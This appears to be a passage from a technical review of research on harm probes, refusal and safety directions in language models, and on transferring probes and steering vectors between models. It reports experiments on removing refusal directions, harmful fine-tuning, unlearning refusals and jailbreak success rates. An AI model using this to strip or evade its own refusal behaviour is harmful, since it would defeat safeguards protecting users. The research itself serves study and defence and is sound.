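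The result may reflect the prompts more than harm. Every probe compared ten prompts about one kind of harm with the same ten harmless instructions from another dataset. In the earlier Olmo 3 example, a shared harmless set was enough to give two unrelated harm directions a cosine of 0.5. For 55 vectors of equal length with the same cosine r between every pair, the leading direction accounts for (1 + 54r)/55 of the total. A cosine of 0.5 gives 51%, and 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95. So the shared baseline can't produce the result by itself, but style differences between the two datasets could account for the rest.

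The probes' performance on new data supports this suspicion. In Llama, the probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same sources, but only 65% on what should be the easy task of distinguishing harmful requests from school mathematics problems. In Qwen, they labelled most of the new harmful requests as safe.

After removing each probe's direction from Llama's activations, the researchers fitted new probes that were also highly accurate. They conclude that the representation of each kind of harm is more complex than a single direction. But any two sets of ten prompts differ in so many ways that several directions should separate them, whatever the prompts are about.

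Removing the shared direction from Llama raised the number of safe replies to 100 harmful requests from 89 to 91, and removing all 55 directions had the same effect. Steering against the shared direction worked much better. It produced up to 100% safe replies and lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%. Shah and colleagues report only a small loss on a multiple-choice exam, but the exam doesn't measure whether the model started to refuse harmless requests, which is the most likely side effect.

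### Does safety have its own subspace?

Contamination would be easier to avoid if safety occupied a region that nothing else used. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, starting with weights instead of activations. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its tuned version gives the change due to post-training, and singular value decomposition ranks the directions of that change by size. If Δ is the weight change from later fine-tuning and P projects onto the top directions, PΔ is the part of Δ that lies along the main directions of the post-training change.

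If those directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should use them more than harmless fine-tuning does. But when models were fine-tuned on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, the projection kept about as much of one update as of the other, and no more than a projection onto random directions did. However, the part it kept had an unusually large effect for its size. It improved mathematics more than an equally large random part did, and it also made models more harmful. The same held for directions from tuning on safety data alone. The top directions therefore seem to be ones where any training has a large effect.

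The paper also tested a defence that removed the part of the update along the top directions after fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when random directions were removed, and mathematics accuracy fell faster. Among the updates from mathematics, harmful and safety training, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

Ponkshe and colleagues report that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions of activation space. This is compatible with the accurate harm probes in many other studies, because a probe needs only one direction in which the classes differ. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the second varies between −100 and 100 in both groups. Almost all the variation is along the second coordinate, but the first separates the groups perfectly.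 The overlap is a problem for interventions that remove a whole subspace, because they also remove everything else the model stores there.

### Does pretraining or safety tuning raise contamination?

If the pretraining data contains too few examples of toxicity, the model's toxicity direction may also carry other concepts, as the experiment with 4chan posts suggested. Safety tuning may cause the harmfulness direction to carry refusal as well.

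The side-effect experiments by Siu and colleagues, Goyal and Daumé, and Mushtaq and colleagues can't isolate either cause, because they all used tuned models from different developers. A rough comparison of the unlearning results doesn't suggest that heavier safety tuning causes more contamination. Mistral originally refused fewer cybersecurity requests than Qwen, yet unlearning those refusals did more damage to its other refusals. With only two models, the difference could easily have another cause.

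None of these studies makes the comparisons that would show whether safety tuning causes the contamination. One such comparison would be to steer the base, tuned and refusal-removed versions of the same model at the same relative strength, using vectors fitted on balanced data, and measure the side effects in each. If safety tuning is the cause, the base model should have less contamination. Base models often fail to answer questions in the required format, so this comparison would need to use the probabilities that the models assign to fixed answers.

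Researchers could measure how toxicity steering affects other concepts, such as informality or anger, in versions of Olmo-1B pretrained on different amounts of 4chan text. If having few toxic examples in pretraining leaves toxicity tied to other concepts, these side effects should shrink as toxic text becomes more common.

Researchers could test whether safety-tuning data link the refusal direction to harmfulness by training two copies of the same instruction-tuned model. In the first copy's data, every refusal would follow a harmful request. The second copy's data would also include refusals of harmless requests for other reasons, such as missing information, and safe answers to some sensitive requests, so that harmfulness and refusal vary separately. If steering along each copy's refusal direction changed judgments of harm less in the second copy than in the first, that would be good evidence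 that the tuning data create the link.

### Remedies and their costs

Matched pairs deal with correlated labels. If each harmful text has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, violence is equally common in both classes and the 0.7b term disappears from the mean difference. Writing such pairs takes work, though, and they balance only the concepts their writers thought of. They also tend to lower probe scores.

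Researchers can instead balance existing data by taking the mean difference separately among texts with and without violence, then averaging the two. This estimate is less precise because it can depend heavily on a few texts. With 100 texts in each class of the worked example, only 10 harmful texts don't involve violence, and half of the estimate depends on them. The sampling variance is about 2.2 times that of the ordinary mean difference, so researchers would need more than twice as many texts to get an equally stable direction.

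Orthogonalisation removes the second concept from a finished direction:

v becomes v − (v·b) b

where b has length 1. Applied to a + 0.7b, it recovers a exactly. But it requires a clean direction for the second concept, and that direction may itself carry some of the first. If the model's own directions overlap, orthogonalisation also removes part of the target. With a cosine of 0.5 between a and b, the remaining vector has 87% of a's length, and with a cosine of 0.9 only 44%. Later layers can still mix concepts that are at right angles where researchers intervene.

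In the over-refusal experiments, partial orthogonalisation protected safety under jailbreaks better than the mean difference in all four models, but only by 3 to 6 points. In Gemma, it also halved the increase in borderline requests answered, from 18 points to 9. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did not reduce this benefit, and the partially orthogonalised vector increased answers to a second, harder set of borderline requests by 57 points, compared with 15 for the mean difference.

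When the intervention is training, researchers can add examples of the behaviour they want to keep. Mushtaq and colleagues did this with refusals from the other domains. After physical-safety unlearning in Mistral, the added examples raised cybersecurity refusals from 10% to 70%, slightly above the original rate, but bias refusals reached only 57%, compared with 97% originally. In Qwen, cybersecurity refusals reached 55%, compared with 93% originally. The added examples hardly weakened the intended change, but they protect only the domains they cover, and not always fully.

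Conditional steering applies an unchanged vector to only some prompts. It steers only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and a reference direction is on the required side of a threshold. In tests by Siu and colleagues, conditional steering for refusal was as effective as steering without any limit on changed predictions, and its side effects were close to those of the default setting. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting. However, steering Llama not to contradict a supplied text still left it partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral dilemmas.

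For bias, the gate opened too often, and it may have been detecting the multiple-choice format. The bias questions and many of the tests for side effects are multiple-choice, but the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold are not. Siu and colleagues instead attribute the problem to a resemblance between the bias questions and those instructions. That is less likely because, for implicit bias, most of the gates in Llama and Qwen distinguished the two groups almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96 or more. The gate is a probe, so correlated labels can contaminate it. Setting its threshold with multiple-choice questions on other subjects would be a simple fix.

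Jailbreaks are harder for a gate to handle. A gate meant to reduce over-refusal has to open for harmless requests that sound dangerous, but stay closed for dangerous ones that sound harmless. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations for jailbroken requests lay close to those for harmless ones at the layer studied, so a gate there would probably open for many jailbreaks.

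## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one model to another

Most directions discussed so far were native, which means researchers fitted them in the same model where they used them. A carried direction comes from a different model, and researchers have to map it into the new model's activation space because the two models' axes are unrelated. If the direction works after mapping, the models must share some structure, but how much we can infer they share depends on how researchers fitted the map.

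### Fitting a map

Researchers run the same texts through models A and B and record a pair of activations for each text, h_A and h_B. They then look for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Ridge regression finds them by minimising

sum over texts of |h_B − M h_A − b|² + λ|M|²

where |M|² is the sum of the squared entries of M. M has millions of entries, and the penalty λ keeps them from fitting accidents in the sample. The texts need no labels, because the regression uses only the paired activations.

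A steering vector v is a displacement. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + v, the mapped activation moves by

M(h_A + v) + b − (M h_A + b) = M v

so the carried steering vector is M v.

A probe w turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. Computing that score in B requires an estimate of h_A from h_B, and therefore a second map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Then

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

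The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The carried probe is Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map.

Suppose B's activations are the same as A's except that the first of two coordinates is ten times as large. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B, but a probe of (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The activation (2, 3) has a probe score of 5 in A, and the matching activation in B, (20, 3), has the same score with the carried probe. Using (10, 1) as the probe would give 203, with 200 coming from the first coordinate. The rules for carrying steering vectors and probes agree if B's space is a rotated copy of A's.

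The choice of rule also matters in real models. Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Probes carried into Gemma by the probe rule kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. Those carried by the steering rule kept at most 17%, and one ranked the classes in reverse. Gemma's mean difference had 62% to 81% of the native effect in Llama and Qwen when carried by the steering rule, but hardly steered them when carried by the probe rule.

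Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless use the forward map to transfer their probes. This makes sense because their probes are differences between class means. The forward map turns A's class means into estimates of B's, so the difference between the mapped means estimates B's own mean difference. The transferred probe should therefore work about as well as a mean-difference probe computed directly in B, regardless of how well the original worked in A.

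### Model stitching

An older use of these maps is model stitching, in which one model runs its first layers and another finishes the computation from the mapped activation. Lenc and Vedaldi applied stitching to image networks in 2015. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues stitched together smaller and larger models from the same family. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty for failing to undo each other.

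A stitched model that starts in GPT-2 small and finishes in GPT-2 medium had a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model alone (3.07) and worse than the medium one (2.77). With Gemma-2, going from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one raised the larger model's loss from 2.36 to 3.28, so the correct next token got about 40% of its former probability, on a geometric average. That doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' description of such results as close to the original performance.

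Probes transferred well. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe from Pythia-70M was about as accurate in Pythia-160M as one trained on that model. Steering vectors that make Gemma reply in another language transferred less consistently. They worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. None of these tests involved safety concepts. The paired models had also learned from the same data, which favours transfer.

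### 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues tested every ordered pair of the 11 chat models in their survey. They carried a refusal direction for steering, a correctness direction for choosing among answers, and a probe for positive film reviews. They measured success for the first two as

recovery = (carried effect − no intervention) / (native effect − no intervention)

and steered each target at the strength its native direction needed. Refusal steering covers only 100 pairs, because Mistral-7B refuses too rarely to serve as a target.

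The table shows how recovery depends on the texts used to fit the map. The sentiment column gives accuracy instead of recovery, and native probes score 89.5% there. Negative recovery means using the direction to choose answers gave worse results than the target model got without it.

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
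| School mathematics only | 2% | 15% | −66% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar task texts from other datasets | 88% | 82% | 73% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and task texts | 102% | 98% | 88% | 89.6% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −6% | −150% | 52.2% |

The 5,400 ordinary questions came from nine areas, including mathematics, law and programming. For refusal, the task texts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions not used to fit or test the direction. Using only 16 of each gave the same average recovery, though the weakest of 500 runs recovered only 44%. Random directions from the source model, carried through the map for ordinary questions, had no effect on refusal, so the effect is specific to the carried refusal direction.

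Once the map included task texts, model family and size made almost no difference to refusal steering. Average recovery was 102% both within and across families, and the direction from Llama-3.2-1B worked as well in Llama-3.1-70B as the 70B model's own direction.

Removing the refusal direction transferred less completely, with 71% recovery for ordinary questions and 82% with task texts. Much of the shortfall came from using one direction at every layer. Recovery reached 101% when Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map and carried a direction separately for each layer.

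The 102% is weaker evidence of shared structure than it appears. A map fitted on both harmful and harmless prompts must send A's average activation for each kind close to B's, or its error will be large. It will therefore carry the difference between A's averages onto the difference between B's, even if the two spaces have little else in common. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence, because that map was fitted without harmful requests.

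Armstrong and colleagues point out that the transfer also saves no labelling for refusal. In the same runs, a native direction built from the same 32 prompts recovered 97% of the full native effect, while the carried direction recovered 103%. Transfer helped more with sentiment. With ten unlabelled reviews added to the map, the carried probe was 9 percentage points more accurate than a native probe built from ten labelled reviews.

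### Coverage

The texts used to fit the map matter because ridge regression can learn where a direction in A goes in B only if the texts' activations vary enough along that direction. If they don't vary along it at all, the penalty sets the map to zero there.

More precisely, take the directions along which the texts' activations vary independently of one another. For each of these, let s be the sum of the squared variation over the texts. The map keeps a share

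s / (s + λ)

of any component along that direction. Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score c as the length of what remains of the source direction after this shrinkage, divided by its original length. Suppose a direction consists of two equal components, λ is 1, and s is 99 for the first component and 1 for the second. The map keeps 99% of one component and 50% of the other, so c is 0.78. Adding texts that raise the second s to 19 increases c to 0.97. The calculation needs no labels from B.

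They also prove a limit on the angle θ between the carried and native directions. If B's activations are a linear function of A's plus noise, then, averaging over the noise,

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the direction. For refusal, c averaged 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with task texts. If κ is 1, these values limit the angle to 28 and 6 degrees. But if κ is above about 2.1, the first limit excludes nothing, so the case for the score rests mostly on experiments.

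Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage (c) and success was 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for ARC-Challenge, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. However, these runs repeat a small set of text mixtures across the same 11 models. When the map used only ordinary questions, coverage did not predict which model pairs would do better at refusal steering (correlation −0.05). Coverage can therefore be used to detect unsuitable texts, but not to judge how well two models match.

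The score isn't comparable between concepts either. With ordinary questions, refusal had coverage of 0.88 and recovery of 54%, while TruthfulQA had coverage of 0.64 and recovery of 77%.

A map can fail to transfer a direction even when it was fitted on texts about the right subject. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC-Challenge, yet the ARC direction barely transferred. That direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, whereas the map's texts contained only questions. A map fitted only on users' requests might fail in the same way for a deception probe applied to a model's replies.

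### Between base and tuned models

Armstrong and colleagues also used four base models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The table shows average recovery, first with ordinary questions alone and then with task texts added. For sentiment, recovery is the share of the native probe's above-chance accuracy that the transferred probe keeps.

| Transfer | TruthfulQA | Sentiment | ARC-Challenge |
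|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to its own chat version | 85%, 99% | 90%, 101% | 44%, 80% |
| Chat model to its own base version | 98%, 101% | 107%, 97% | 34%, 92% |
| Base model to other chat models | 72%, 97% | 81%, 93% | 24%, 88% |
| Chat model to other base models | 78%, 101% | 66%, 93% | −63%, 68% |

With ordinary questions, transfer worked better between two versions of the same model than between different models. We would expect this if post-training leaves much of the base model's structure in place. The results come from a single random seed, and each of the first two rows is based on only two to four pairs of versions.

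They did not test refusal, because base models don't refuse reliably. This leaves out the most interesting case, since Du and colleagues' refusal directions often failed when reused directly after post-training. Researchers could use a map fitted on ordinary questions to transfer a base model's refusal direction to its chat version. If the mapped direction worked where the original failed, post-training would have moved the direction along with the rest of the activation space.

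### Probes and steering compared

Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering vectors between the same models, using a different rule for each. They fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the range over six ordered pairs of models. The "unknown" direction concerns whether a model can answer a factual question. Its steering effect is the increase in "I don't know" answers on questions where the model was wrong and inconsistent.

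| Concept | Probe's above-chance AUROC kept | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Unknown | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment together, steering retained less after the transfer than the probe did in 11 of 12 cases. But AUROC overstates how well the probes are preserved. Suppose a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97, with normally distributed scores and class means 2.66 standard deviations apart. A carried probe with 70% of that separation has an AUROC of 0.91, which is 86% of the native probe's advantage over chance. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, it would catch only 32% of positives, compared with 63% for the native probe.

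When Sadeghi and Becker compared class separations instead of AUROCs, probes carried to another model kept 65% to 79% of the separation, and steering kept a smaller share of its effect than the probes did in only 9 of 12 cases. This pattern still held in all six truthfulness cases and all six for "unknown". By their preset thresholds, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The results suggest that probes transfer more reliably than steering vectors, but they come from only three models.

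### Why the results differ

Armstrong and colleagues summarise two other studies that were less successful. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families*, used ridge regression to map a misalignment direction between four model families. The mapped direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, reports that steering transferred for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and worked less well in smaller ones.

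The texts used to fit the maps explain much of the apparent conflict between Sadeghi and Becker's results and those of Armstrong and colleagues. Sadeghi and Becker's maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variation in model B's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts. Their steering results are also in line with the 54% that Armstrong and colleagues got from ordinary questions. Fitting the maps on truthfulness and sentiment texts as well would test whether steering then transfers as well as the probes do.

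The number of texts is a less likely explanation. Sadeghi and Becker used more than twice as many texts as Armstrong and colleagues, whose recovery nearly doubled when they added 32 prompts. The number of models matters more, because pairs that share a model aren't independent. For the 54% figure, treating pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of 47% to 59%, while resampling models gives 37% to 70%. An interval from three models would be even wider.

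The choice of metric also affects how well steering appears to transfer. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effect of steering a model in chat with the effect when the same model works as a tool-using agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on steering strength. A ratio comparing steering effects in two different models could also be misleading if it is measured at only one strength.

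In Armstrong and colleagues' data, this problem is moderate. Averaging over all strengths changes recovery from 54% to 67% for ordinary questions and from 102% to 95% with task texts, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Stronger steering didn't make up the difference either, so the direction from ordinary questions isn't simply too weak. Averaged over targets, it made models refuse at most 62% of harmless requests, compared with 88% for the native direction.

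Poor coverage could explain why Syed's mapped direction was no better than a random one, but not why random directions had a sizeable effect when they had almost none in Armstrong and colleagues' refusal tests. Perhaps the steering was strong enough to disrupt the models whatever its direction, or any disturbance changed the misalignment score. It would help to compare the native direction with random ones at strengths that cause equal side effects. If the native direction doesn't have a larger effect than the random ones either, there is no specific effect to transfer.

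Armstrong and colleagues cite refusal steering as evidence against Agarwal's size limit, because it recovered 97% and 102% in their two smallest target models, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their ARC results fit Agarwal's finding better. When the map included task texts, every source model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86% on average, while results for the two smallest sources ranged from −25% to 89% across targets. Small models may lack a good correctness direction to transfer, even if they have a good refusal direction.

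### Comparing directions through shared prompts

Researchers can also compare models without fitting a regression. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, ran 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, through five chat models. They described each mean-difference direction by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation, after subtracting the average activation over all anchors. The resulting 300 numbers have the same meaning in every model, even when the models' activations have different dimensions.

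They carried a direction into a new model by averaging the source models' lists and using the result as weights in a sum of the new model's anchor activations. This required no labelled examples for the new model. Detection performance was nearly the same with only 75 anchors.

The lists for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to each other over ten behaviours. Gemma-2-9B's average similarity to those four was only 0.19. The table shows six of the behaviours. "Refusal" compares harmful requests with harmless ones. The AUROCs are for probes trained on the other models' anchor coordinates and applied to the model named.

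| Behaviour | Cosine among the four | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC, the four | AUROC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Factual questions | 0.71 to 0.93 | −0.14 to −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
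| Science | 0.41 to 0.72 | −0.11 to −0.03 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The high cosines may overstate how similar the models' directions are. Eighty of the 300 anchors come from safety datasets. If two models' directions merely separate these 80 from the rest, their lists will look alike even if they don't match within either group. For some behaviours, the directions come from comparing different datasets, such as toxic comments with news articles, so their similarity may reflect topic and style. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximise the similarity between families.

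They report detailed steering results only for Mistral. Moving from strong negative to strong positive steering raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 64% to 86% with the carried vector, from 58% to 89% with the native one, and from 79% to 82% with a random one. These rates count every reply that a safety classifier labels safe, including harmless answers that aren't refusals. This may be why Mistral's rate is 81% without steering, although it rarely refused in Armstrong and colleagues' survey. For sentiment and emotion, the carried vector had a little under half the effect of the native one.

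Kim and Han treat Gemma as a partial exception to a shared structure. However, Armstrong and colleagues also used Gemma-2-9B, and refusal steering recovered at least 97% in every target model when the map included task texts. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest a reason for the difference. Sentiment directions carried from Llama and Qwen into Gemma-3-12B had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet produced 72% and 70% of that mean difference's steering effect. Gemma's mean difference has an uninformative part that makes it a poor detector and can also dominate a cosine. Correcting the directions for scatter raised the similarity to as much as 0.50 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen.

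Gemma's low similarity may therefore come partly from using raw mean differences. Repeating the anchor comparison with length-normalised activations and a correction for scatter would test this.

### What transfer shows about shared structure

The models arrange texts in similar ways. Armstrong and colleagues measured this with linear CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same texts without fitting a map between them, and equals 1 for a perfect match. It averaged 0.84 at middle depth, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the texts. This agrees with the convergence hypothesis, although the similarity could partly reflect the texts' shared vocabulary. A pair of untrained models would be a useful control, as untrained models were for probes.

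Even a perfect transfer wouldn't show that two models represent concepts identically, because a linear map can change angles, including the angle between harmfulness and refusal. The maps fitted on all nine areas of ordinary questions also predicted only about 47% of the variation in the target model's activations on new questions from those areas. A map fitted on eight areas predicted activations in the ninth less accurately than that area's average activation did.

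A carried probe can succeed even when the two models differ in the property it is meant to detect. Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" probes transferred well, yet the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer (Cohen's kappa was between 0.56 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The probes may have detected a shared feature of the questions, such as how obscure their subjects are, more than what each model knows. Testing carried probes on questions that only one of the models can answer would distinguish between these explanations.
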